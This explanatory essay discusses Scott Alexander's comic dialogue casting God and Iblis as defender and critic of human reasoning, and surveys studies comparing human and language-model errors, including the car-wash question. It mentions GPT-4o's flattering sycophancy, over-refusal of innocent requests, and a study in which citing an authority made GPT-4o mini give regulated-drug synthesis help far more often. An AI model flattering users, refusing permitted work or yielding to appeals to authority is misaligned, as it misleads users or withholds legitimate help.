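# Scott Alexander's "What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?" and double standards in judging AI

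## What happens in the dialogue, and what was it answering?

*What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* is a comic dialogue that the American psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 2 September 2025. It is written as a podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel hosts God, who made humans and is proud of them, and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, who thinks they cannot really reason. Nearly all of Iblis's criticisms of humans are ones that sceptics were already making of artificial intelligence.

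Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people within a few years. He believes the technology is powerful but also dangerous, and in one of the forecast's two endings AI kills nearly everyone. He told a critic in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the AI of 2025 was like the steam engine of 1765, and gave roughly even odds that by the late 2030s it would be obvious that AI had changed humanity forever.

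The AI in question is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of the progress up to 2025 came from scaling, which means training bigger networks on more text with more computing power. The gains followed fairly smooth curves, known as scaling laws, and sceptics commonly argued that the curves were about to flatten or already had.

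### The title and the devil

The title comes from the eighth Psalm, whose speaker looks at the night sky and wonders why God cares about anything as small as a human being. In the King James Bible, the next verse says that God made man "a little lower than the angels". Alexander's subtitle has "lower than the angels for a short time", which is close to some translations of the line as quoted in the Letter to the Hebrews. This wording suggests that man's lower rank is temporary.

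Iblis suits the part of the critic. In the Quran, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and Iblis refuses because God made him from fire and Adam only from clay. He objects to the material and ignores what Adam can do, although in the second sura Adam has just recited names that the angels did not know. Someone who holds that silicon could never think, whatever it did, is objecting in the same way. Alexander also draws on Genesis, which is the source of the snake in Eden and the giants called nephilim.

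### The summer of 2025

Many of the jokes depend on news from the weeks before. In July OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. Users looked for mistakes and found that the model miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and drew maps with garbled place names. Part of the trouble was that the name "GPT-5" covered several models, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, and the weaker ones answered without the step-by-step "thinking" of the stronger ones. So a defender could answer almost any embarrassing screenshot by saying that the user had picked the wrong mode.

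At the same time, OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was notorious for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, and in April the company had undone an update that made this worse. But many people were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Later in August, Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI, and the financial press discussed whether the boom was a bubble.

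The host, Patel, is also a real person, and Alexander had appeared on his interview podcast in April 2025 to discuss *AI 2027*. Patel regularly asked guests, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic in 2023, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not connected any two facts into a discovery. AI has since made discoveries, so the premise no longer holds, but in September 2025 the question was still unresolved.

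### The examination of Adam

The podcast opens mid-sentence, with God praising the latest mathematical results and "This Terry Tao guy". Terence Tao is a Fields medallist, so he is strong evidence that humans can reason. Iblis grants that humans can give correct answers "in controlled situations" but denies that they understand any of it. He supports this with a series of examples, many of them screenshots of text messages with Adam.

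*God, … Some of Your Early Work on Neural Networks Was Genuinely Groundbreaking, …*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, preserves an earlier wording of the first charge, in which Adam handles "an easy problem" from school but fails on a new one. Alexander later cut "easy", which makes the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar problems clearer.

| Exhibit | Human weakness | Complaint about AI | Defence |
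|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | Adam solves a type he met at school, then is lost on a new problem that needs the same function | Models repeat what resembles their training data and cannot transfer it | God blames the architecture: without a scratchpad, humans hold about seven items in mind. Iblis should have used "Thinking Mode" |
| Linda | Told that Linda has strong political concerns, people rate "bank teller and feminist" as likelier than "bank teller", which is impossible | Models follow the feel of a story and ignore its logic | God says the wording makes the first option sound like "bank teller and not a feminist" |
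| Bricks and feathers | Adam says that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of feathers | Models match surface words and have no world model, no inner picture of how things behave | God never said that humans were perfect |
| Map of Europe | A woman with a PhD draws it from memory, with Baltic states called Estonica, Lithia and Latvuania | "PhD-level" models draw maps with nonsense labels | God asks, "Was it an Education PhD?" Patel says that a mind stores the shape in compressed form, with most detail where it matters to her |
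| Surgeon riddle | A surgeon says that an injured boy is her son, and people who have just heard about the boy's father do not think of a mother | Models give the stock answer, "his mother", even after someone rewrites the riddle to make the surgeon the father | God says that humans make mistakes but have come a long way |

People get the surgeon riddle wrong by not realizing that the surgeon is the mother, while models make the opposite mistake and give that answer even when the question rules it out. Iblis's explanation, that humans are "obligate bullshitters" who finish a story the way such stories usually end, would cover both mistakes. He adds that their speech is full of "um dashes", a pun on the em dash, which many readers had come to see as a sign of machine-written prose.

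### Walls, commandments and snakes

God asks Iblis to look at the trend from australopithecines, who could not talk, to *Homo habilis*, who could grunt a few words, to the latest humans, who are obviously thinking. AI companies made the same case by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Iblis replies that *habilis*, *erectus* and the Neanderthals all got the riddle wrong, so "Scaling chimpanzee brains has failed" and biological intelligence is "hitting a wall". The psychologist Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of the view that LLMs lack a world model, had used the latter phrase in the title of a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

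God mentions ethics, and the charges turn moral. AI developers use the word "alignment" for the work of getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. Human alignment, according to Iblis, is a publicity stunt. God applies "a little bit of reinforcement learning through divine commandment", the humans say the right thing in front of the cameras, and the lesson fails as soon as a case differs slightly from the ones they learned on. In the exhibit, Iblis takes a human who would never hurt a neighbour and asks about someone of another race, and the rule does not carry over. (It is the old question of who counts as a neighbour, which in the Gospel of Luke leads to the parable of the good Samaritan.)

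God answers that this was an obsolete version and that deliberative reasoning has fixed the fault. Iblis says the fix led to constant over-refusal, with humans now turning down innocent requests because they look a little like bad ones. His example is a human who objects to someone wearing a kimono, presumably as cultural appropriation. Users of AI models made the same complaint about safety training. God replies with an engineer's joke, "Our area-under-the-curve is steadily increasing". The curve plots correct refusals against mistaken ones at every level of strictness, and a larger area under it means that the system is better at telling bad requests from innocent ones.

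Iblis then turns to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. He reports that humans comply with malicious requests about ten times as often if an "Authority Figure" appears to back them, which recalls Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. God protests that Iblis is lying to the subject. The human believes that everyone else has considered the matter and approved, and universal agreement is some evidence that a thing is right. Developers can say much the same when a tester deceives a model into misbehaving.

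Iblis credits the best jailbreaks to "a guy named Pliny". This is Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonym of someone well known for posting jailbreaks on X, not the Roman author. Iblis's favourite, "I Am A Snake", is the temptation of Eve.

### Nursery rhymes, flattery and money

The Patel in the dialogue then asks the real Patel's question about humans instead of AIs. Humans know a great many facts, so why don't they combine them into discoveries? English speakers have had tens of thousands of chances to notice that adjectives come in a fixed order, with opinion before size and colour before origin, yet most are surprised to hear it. Some people reach old age without noticing that "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", "Baa Baa Black Sheep" and the alphabet song share a tune. The comments on Astral Codex Ten gave this argument some support. Several readers had not noticed the shared tune until they had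 children or read the post, another could not believe that anyone had missed it, and others insisted that "Baa Baa Black Sheep" goes differently. A reader also pointed out that Alexander had listed the adjectives in the wrong order, and he corrected the text.

God answers that no mind immediately sees everything that follows from what it knows. He says he once forgot whether P = NP and needed "fifteen, maybe thirty seconds" to work it out again. P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in mathematics, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Iblis asks how long the humans took. God says that better reasoning models are on the way, and that by the scaling laws humans will get there once their brains pass 2,000 cubic centimetres, up from an average of about 1,350 now. Iblis dismisses this as "Lines on graphs!" and says that every exponential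 eventually turns into a sigmoid, a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off.

He then turns to current harms. He objects that each human needs eight glasses of water a day, a parody of complaints about the water that data centres use for cooling. He also calls humans sycophants. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that his example of sycophancy contains the Hebrew words *hazan et hakol*, "who feeds all", from the Jewish grace after meals, so the flattery is prayer addressed to God. God gives almost exactly OpenAI's excuse, saying that this was "the 4o model", that it has a successor, and that he kept it available because some users liked it and have nobody else to support them.

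Iblis is tired of excuses. He says that scaling chimpanzees is a bubble, that each geological eon of it will make the crash worse, and that talk of "the image of the divine" is meant to keep the money coming and "leave angel investors holding the bag". He finds the success stories worse than the failures. He knows angels who believe they have "human girlfriends", talk to them for hours every day, and in some cases have fathered nephilim, the offspring of heavenly beings and human women in Genesis. AI companions were also in the news after Elon Musk's company xAI released a flirtatious animated one in July.

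God's closing speech takes up most of the last part and doesn't revisit the exhibits. He tells Iblis that testing humans until something breaks and then wanting to scrap them comes from "a desire to hate everything", although he allows that critics keep him honest. His reply is closer to testimony than to argument. He sees something of himself in humans even when they blunder, and he calls their first steps towards real thought a miracle: "We're making clay think!" He thinks of them as his children. Alexander's interest in forecasting shows when God adds that a parent must work very hard to pass on values "or else you'll have a really bad time". God concedes that the scaling laws may break down, but he can't imagine not wanting to see what happens if they hold.

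Patel thanks both guests and plugs God's forthcoming book, the Holy Bible. He then discloses that he is "an investor in several forms of biological intelligence", which he says had no bearing on his choice of guest.

### Earlier satires of the same kind

Readers recognised the form, and one quoted "Artificial Flight and Other Myths", a 2010 piece from the webcomic *Dresden Codak*, in which learned birds dismiss artificial flight as little more than fantasy. The birds concede that automation has made great strides, but they mock the futurists who expect powered flying machines within fifty years. Both pieces replace the usual human judges, but the birds still judge machines, while Alexander's dialogue puts humans, including the reader, under judgement.

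Terry Bisson's short story "They're Made Out of Meat" (1991) is closer to him in that respect. Two aliens discuss a newly found species, and one of them cannot accept that meat can think. In Mark Twain's *Letters from the Earth*, Satan reports to his fellow archangels on the absurdity of mankind. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had written a similar satire on AI, framed as a letter by Satan unearthed by an archaeological expedition, and had independently made the joke that a human is a scaled-up chimpanzee.

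## What does the argument prove, and what does it leave open?

Iblis makes the same inference with nearly every exhibit: a human has failed a simple test, so humans don't really understand. Most readers reject this at once, because they know that people understand plenty of things and still get riddles wrong. The joke works because many people accept the same inference about language models. Set out in premises, the parity argument looks like this:

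1. Critics infer from a type of failure, such as falling for the wording of a riddle, that models do not understand.
2. Humans fail in that way too.
3. Humans understand.
4. So a failure of that type does not, by itself, show a lack of understanding.

One person who understands something and still gets it wrong is enough to prove the conclusion. The comments on Astral Codex Ten include a few examples. A reader with a doctorate in mathematics got the Linda question wrong over breakfast and found the reason obvious once aware of the mistake. Another reader asked why models solve hard riddles and then fail easy ones. Alexander replied that he had just written a sophisticated theological comedy, which 11,000 people had read within an hour, and had put the text bubbles in the wrong order in every screenshot. The reader reasonably answered that these were different skills.

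The argument doesn't show that models understand. A program that answered "bricks" to every question would also make Adam's mistake about the bricks and feathers, and nobody would take the mistake as a sign of thought.

The monk Gaunilo used an argument of the same shape in the eleventh century. Anselm of Canterbury had tried to prove that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, since otherwise one could conceive of something greater. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks, 2005) sets out Gaunilo's answer that if this proof were sound, an equally sound one would show that a greatest conceivable island exists. Gaunilo had shown that the proof must go wrong somewhere, though not where, and he was not trying to persuade anyone that God did not exist. Anselm's defenders could still look for a difference between God and an island that would rescue the proof, just as a critic of AI can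 look for a difference between human failures and machine failures.

### Two earlier essays

Alexander had written about arguments like this for years on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex. *Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) discusses arguments whose reasoning would also prove something obviously false. Its example is a person who says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either. When a reader asked how proving too much could be both a fallacy and a valid technique, Alexander admitted that the name was confusing. It refers both to the fallacy of making such an argument and to the technique of pointing out that fallacy.

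The second essay is about people who apply a good standard selectively. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the rancher's. But he puts his takings in the bank and expects the banker to treat them as still his. Alexander objects to Heraclitus applying the theory only to other people's property. He has no objection to a Heraclitus who gives up property altogether, or to one who lives normally while bearing the theory in mind.

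His other example is closer to the dispute about AI. A "Science Czar" rejects a study in favour of the minimum wage because its threshold for statistical significance is too lax. When the economists return with a result that meets a stricter threshold, he complains that it only shows a correlation. They persuade every country in the world to split in half for a ten-year randomised trial, and he worries that other teams may have left contrary results unpublished. Then somebody finds a nonsignificant trend against the minimum wage in six Ohio restaurants, and he declares the debate over. Each of his objections was reasonable, but he dropped them all when he liked the answer. A critic of AI does much the same by attributing a model's olympiad medal to memorisation but accepting one screenshot of it miscounting the letters in "blueberry" as proof that it can't think.

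An argument that proves too much is a bad argument whoever makes it, but an isolated demand for rigour is a fault in how somebody applies a standard. A critic can avoid the second charge by being equally strict with everyone. For example, Alexander says he has no quarrel with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who finds nearly everything insufficiently rigorous.

### The same argument in probabilities

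Logically, the parity argument shows only that a failure doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. Few careful critics thought it did. They would say that a failure is evidence, and that its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the failure is if the system lacks understanding than if it has it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that before the test you think there is a 50% chance that a system understands, and that a system without understanding would fail 60% of the time. Iblis talks as if a system with understanding would almost never fail. If it would fail 1% of the time, failure is 60 times as probable without understanding as with it, and a failed test lowers the chance that the system understands to about 1.6%. But if systems with understanding fail 30% of the time, as people might on a trick question, failure is only twice as probable without understanding,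 and the chance drops to about 33%.

| Invented failure rate with understanding | Invented failure rate without it | Chance of understanding after one failure | After one failure and one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 47% |

In the second case, the failure is much weaker evidence, and one success on a similar question nearly cancels it. But failures can add up. On the second set of figures, five in a row on unrelated questions would bring the chance down to about 3%. Iblis makes a similar argument in the Astral Codex Ten post when he allows that God can find an excuse for each exhibit but insists that, taken together, they have only one plausible explanation. This is a better argument than any single screenshot, but it requires him to count the questions that humans got right, which he never does.

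The 30% is the weakest of these figures. It comes from humans, the only minds that everyone agrees can understand, and a machine that understood might fail much less often or on quite different questions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that many people would get the bricks and feathers question wrong, but not somebody who could win gold at a mathematics olympiad. If so, the right rate for a model with olympiad results is closer to 1% than to 30%, and its failure is again strong evidence that it doesn't understand. We can only decide between the two figures by measuring how often people and models make these errors.

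### Accepting the consequence

A critic can also reject the third premise and say that humans don't have the thing in question either. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said this about general intelligence, the supposed ability to handle any kind of problem, and thought Alexander had shown very well that humans lack it. The commenter concluded that companies promising artificial general intelligence are promising something different in kind from the only intelligence we know, and that it isn't clear such a thing is possible.

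This is consistent, and the charge of a double standard doesn't apply to it. But if people run countries and laboratories without general intelligence, then a model could lack it too and still do their jobs or cause them serious harm. Another commenter noted that people usually argue that AI will never be general in order to conclude that it will never replace or endanger anyone, which doesn't follow if people aren't general either.

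One commenter argued similarly that a human brain running a thousand times faster would just fail a thousand times faster at any problem beyond its abilities, and that the same probably went for LLMs. Another reader replied that a person with such a brain could use the extra time to learn all of mathematics and then develop whatever was missing. The first commenter answered that a thousand years of study might teach an unmathematical person a little more, but wouldn't turn them into another Terence Tao.

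*LLM Problems Observed in Humans*, an essay from January 2026, makes a similar argument to Alexander's without the fiction, and is harder on humans than he is. It starts from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The essay suggests that because models improve and people don't, the bar will keep rising until people can't pass. It then lists familiar complaints about models and argues that they apply to people too. People lose track of details in a long explanation and need the crucial facts repeated, and unlike with a model, there is no bigger version to upgrade to. The essay says that more context and evidence will often correct a model's hallucination, but that people cling to theirs. One reading it offers, which it calls cynical, is that humans need to be enhanced or replaced.

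The parity argument removes a reason for ranking models below people, but it doesn't support that last step of ranking them above people. Showing that models do better would require comparing them with particular people on particular tasks, using a stronger benchmark than a distracted friend.

### Is Iblis a straw man?

Some readers thought Alexander had argued against too weak a version of the opposing view. One reader on Astral Codex Ten called the dialogue a comically bad straw man and used its bricks example to explain why. The reader argued that when Gary Marcus says models lack a world model, he points to cases such as a system that mislabels the parts of a bicycle and can't tell that the result is nonsense. A person who says that bricks are heavier has taken a mental shortcut and would see the mistake on reflection. The reader thought these were different failures, and that the dialogue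 used Marcus's term but left out his argument.

A defender replied that it isn't a straw man if people have actually made the arguments, and that these were some of the most common ones in the blog's comments and elsewhere. This seems right, since Iblis's lines are close to things that people were posting that summer. So the critics instead accused Alexander of attacking a weak man, a real but poor argument that a writer picks in place of better ones. One compared him to Richard Dawkins mocking people on their way out of Sunday Mass when he could have debated a theologian. Another commenter doubted that "weak man" fits an argument that most of the other side uses, since a common mistake is worth correcting even if the experts don't make it.

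The dialogue works as a reply to people who post a screenshot and conclude that a model can't think. But Iblis admits very little about what humans can do, so the dialogue doesn't answer a critic who begins by admitting what models can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, grants in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* that models have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

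Some critics are also asking about reliability rather than understanding. On DevelopSense, a site about software testing, James Bach and a co-author list "syndromes" they have seen in language models, including incuriosity, where a model avoids asking for clarification. When people say that models behave just like humans, the two reply that the likeness is often to "very dysfunctional, incompetent, and unreliable humans". Critics can object to a model's unreliability without deciding whether it understands anything, just as an employer can turn down an unreliable applicant without settling that question.

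### Freddie deBoer and next-token prediction

The American writer Freddie deBoer raised an objection that doesn't depend on failures. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. In his comment on Astral Codex Ten, deBoer argued that the model does nothing more than this, that it doesn't reason, and that it doesn't know how its answer will end when it begins. He thought "stochastic parrot", a well-known phrase for a machine that strings words together by probability, was accurate, and he asked how such a thing could ever become superintelligent. His objection would be a reason to deny understanding even to a model that never made a mistake, so the parity argument as stated above can't answer it.

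Alexander replied that next-token prediction is the goal of training, not the method the trained model uses. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but calling a human a "gene-spreader" doesn't explain how a human does long division. Similarly, a network that has to predict the next digit in pages of arithmetic does better if it develops a way to multiply. Whether a model thinks depends on the functions it has developed, and Alexander said researchers still knew very little about those. He also asked what such functions would have to contain for deBoer to call them thinking.

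Research on how models work weakens one part of deBoer's case. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Alexander linked to, researchers traced what happens inside a model as it writes. When the model composed rhyming verse, it often picked possible rhyme words before it began the line. DeBoer also quoted Google's Gemini, which told him that LLMs don't think, but a model's statements on the subject are weak evidence either way. When another commenter put a similar question to xAI's Grok, it answered that it could form insights beyond statistical patterns.

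Predicting text is also only one stage of the training. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this point in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), noting that a model fresh from that stage is nothing like ChatGPT, because in ordinary text what follows a question is usually not the answer. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had shown this by asking two versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5, about the capital and language of France. The version that had only learned to predict text responded with more questions, including one about the country's currency. The version with further training answered that the capital was Paris and the language French.

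Alexander built on Piper's piece in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which compares AI companies to evolution. Neither could specify in advance everything a mind would need to know, so both relied on learning by prediction. A person who works out where a tiger will pounce doesn't experience this as calculating the next sensation, and similarly, a model solving a maths problem needn't be looking up which tokens tend to follow which.

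The argument answers deBoer's claim that prediction rules out thought, but it doesn't show that the training produced thought. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a more cautious essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about right to conclude that training on prediction profoundly shapes what models write, but that we don't know whether prediction describes how they work or which abilities such training can produce.

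Alexander also suggested that human thought itself grew out of prediction, since the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input. Newport's *When it Comes to AI* describes a similar view in a *New Yorker* essay by James Somers, which treats thinking as the use of a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen and finds a resemblance in how LLMs work. If they are right, "it only predicts" is no objection to a model, because it would be equally true of us. But a commenter objected that a related theory, Karl Friston's free energy principle, is broad enough to explain anything. Alexander agreed about Friston and said he was relying on a narrower theory, predictive coding. His positive case therefore depends on an open question in neuroscience, though his distinction between goal and method does not.

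Another reply to deBoer was a parody in which humans are quite different from LLMs because words travel through the brain as electrical signals until they reach "the understandala", a made-up organ where understanding takes place. Understanding seems just as absent from a description of the brain's parts as from a description of a network's parts, so such a description alone can't rule out understanding.

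### Faulting the critic

DeBoer also criticised the dialogue itself, saying that without its comic frame, God's closing speech amounts to telling people to stop criticising a shiny toy. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that God never answers the criticisms directly and instead "makes insinuations about Iblis's character". The objection refers to the line where God calls the endless testing "a character flaw", a desire to hate everything.

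Dismissing Iblis because he hates everything is a poor argument. He may well hate everything, but Adam still got the bricks wrong. The charge is also doubtful as a description of AI sceptics, since one reader who had talked to many of them thought most were afraid for things they loved in human life. Sceptics make the same mistake. Iblis accuses God of being in it for the money, and deBoer called the defensiveness of AI's admirers a powerful piece of evidence, although their tone is no more evidence about the models than Iblis's temper is about humans.

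God's complaint that Iblis keeps prodding "until something snaps" contains a fair point about evidence, though the insult rather hides it. At the invented failure rates of 30% for a system with understanding and 60% for one without, the first would get at least one of ten unrelated questions wrong about 97% of the time, and the second almost always would. If a tester reports only that at least one answer was wrong, that is almost no evidence either way, and the chance of understanding stays at about 49%. Iblis's motives matter only to the extent that they affect which results he shows.

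### No comfort about risk

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten found the dialogue reassuring. Population growth has added an enormous amount of brain tissue to the world in the past century without producing a superintelligence, the commenter argued, so if models are so much like people, there is little reason to worry about adding more silicon. Others replied that models don't share the limits on human brains. A company can keep adding chips, while a human brain has to fit through the mother's pelvis, and no human can read more than a small fraction of what a model takes in.

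Another reader complained that the dialogue left out the most serious criticisms of AI, mass unemployment and human extinction. But those criticisms assume that AI is, or will be, powerful, so defending its abilities makes them stronger. The argument also removes most of the reassurance people might take from chatbots failing at riddles. In the invented example, the chance that the system understands rose from 1.6% to 33% once the failure was one that people might make too. A system that doesn't understand could still be dangerous. One commenter said the danger lies in how efficiently somebody acts on a model's flaws before anyone catches them.

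The essay's moral examples show people who learned the right rules and then dropped them when faced with an unfamiliar neighbour, an authority figure or a snake. A model only as reliable as they are would be a poor choice to put in charge of anything important. One commenter pointed out that people have some idea what to expect from each other because they share motives and fears and have a lifetime of practice, though scammers still fool them regularly. The commenter thought almost none of those intuitions would work on an alien mind, whether or not it was cleverer than a human.

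## Do people and language models fail in the same way?

The parity argument assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes as models, and experiments can test this. Several of Iblis's examples come from well-known psychology research, which has measured these mistakes in people.

### The human experiments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although she would be a bank teller in either case.

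In the dialogue, God argues that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", a defence psychologists have also raised. Tversky and Kahneman tested it by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first option, and 57% of people still got it wrong, so the wording explains only about a third of the errors. Asking for counts instead of percentages helped much more. In a similar problem about heart attacks, 65% of people made the mistake when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they had to say how many men out of 100. Psychologists would call this a gap between competence, what people are able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion.

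Mikaela Wapman and Deborah Belle of Boston University gave the surgeon riddle to 197 psychology students and 103 children. Only 14% of the students and 15% of the children said the surgeon was the boy's mother. Having a mother who worked made no difference. But some of the other answers were reasonable, since a boy can have two fathers.

In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an accomplice, but 26 of the men went up to 450 volts. When Milgram later let people choose the level themselves, one in 40 went that high. Iblis's estimate that an authority figure makes humans about ten times as compliant is, if anything, too low. Milgram's critics argue that some of the men suspected the shocks weren't real.

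### Models on similar tests

Models respond to authority too. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. It complied about 5% of the time when the user mentioned the approval of someone who knew nothing about AI, and 95% of the time when the approval came from Andrew Ng, a famous AI researcher. Persuasion had weaker effects in a pilot test on the larger GPT-4o.

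People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, one of what psychologists call content effects. For example, many accept that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses are flowers, which is true but doesn't follow. In work first released in 2022, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that language models made this kind of mistake too. But on a harder puzzle, the Wason selection task, people did much worse than the large models and made different errors.

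Familiar content still overrides logic in models from 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 practical questions that each contain an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, hidden among irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that a strong model had already answered incorrectly, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The models often answered correctly when asked about the same facts without the misleading task, which is another gap between competence and performance.

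The altered surgeon riddle is a similar case. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported in 2025 that some models still said the surgeon was the mother when the question stated that he was the father. They also told models about parents who had agreed to a blood transfusion for their child, and some models advised overriding the parents' refusal, though the parents had not refused. People make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know that it was Noah.

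Some of the most quoted results come from adding irrelevant information to maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) added a needless clause to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They concluded that models were matching patterns, not reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its altered problems, so the experimenters made new ones, and at first they found much the same drop. But many of the added clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. If a problem mentions that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, a careful reader might wonder whether to use that number. On the 117 of 945 problems whose added clause was plainly irrelevant, the models' accuracy fell by no more than about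 two percentage points.

GPT-4o did well on those problems too, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Some of the original errors may have been sensible guesses about what the questioner wanted. One weakness of the repeat is that models sorted the clauses, and two of them disagreed about many borderline ones. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a separate analysis of 20 open-weight models, found that many of the drops on Apple's other reworded problems were statistically weak, though it also found some real failures.

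One reader took Iblis's "I Am A Snake" jailbreak as a reference to a finding about cats. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, including one saying that cats sleep for most of their lives. According to the paper's summary, such additions more than double the chance of a wrong answer. But in the detailed results, the cat sentence alone made no difference to DeepSeek R1, the main model tested, and raised errors by about a quarter in a smaller model. A misleading hint, such as asking whether the answer might be around 175, doubled R1's errors. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% if a problem is counted as failed when any of three added sentences caused an error.

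The paper asserts that people ignore such sentences when told to solve the problem. This is plausible for the cats but doubtful for the hint, since people's estimates are known to shift towards suggested numbers. Training also seems to reduce distraction in models. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on problems with strong distractors got better at resisting them, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

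### The car wash

Few of these studies gave people and models exactly the same question. One question that was given to both began as a joke. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who wanted to wash a car, lived 50 metres from the car wash, and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

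Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that the AI company Opper asked each of 53 models the question ten times. Another company, Rapidata, asked 10,000 people the same question once each, and they chose "walk" or "drive".

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Of the people, 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive", while the models were right in 20% of their 530 runs. So it was wrong to say that any human would get this right, and also wrong to say that humans would do as badly as the models. Seven models scored above the human average and 46 scored below it, with GPT-5 only slightly below.

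The human failure rate of 28.5% happens to be close to the invented 30% in the earlier calculation, so a single answer of "walk" to this question is weak evidence that whoever gave it doesn't understand cars. Some of the 10,000 people may also have pressed a button without reading. The models had to write down their reasons, which were usually about fuel, exercise and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

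Right answers need the same scrutiny as wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar passed its first test by arguing that driving 50 metres is greener than walking, because walking burns calories and growing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

A more detailed study, *The Model Says Walk* (2026), varied the distance. Someone who understands the problem will say "drive" at any distance, because the car has to be at the car wash, whereas walking to a coffee shop makes sense up to some distance. All seven models treated the car wash much like the coffee shop. Mentioning the car made them lean more towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but at 100 metres this was not enough to change the answer for six of them. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had been right only once in ten runs in Opper's test, so it's hard to call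 this a stable difference in understanding.

Wording also matters, as it does in the Linda problem. The question leaves out where the car is, and a helpful listener may assume that nobody would ask if driving were the only option. One user found that two Claude models that had failed all ten of Opper's runs passed once the question included the detail that the dirty car was in the driveway. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, all six models answered correctly when the choice was between walking and "take my car". Surrounding text can also lower accuracy. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with a short prompt containing instructions to reason in set steps, but in at most 30% of trials when the same steps were part of a long commercial prompt.

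The question is now too famous to be a reliable test. In another of Opper's polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro justified its correct answer by citing the finding that 71.5% of people choose to drive.

### Similar errors on different puzzles

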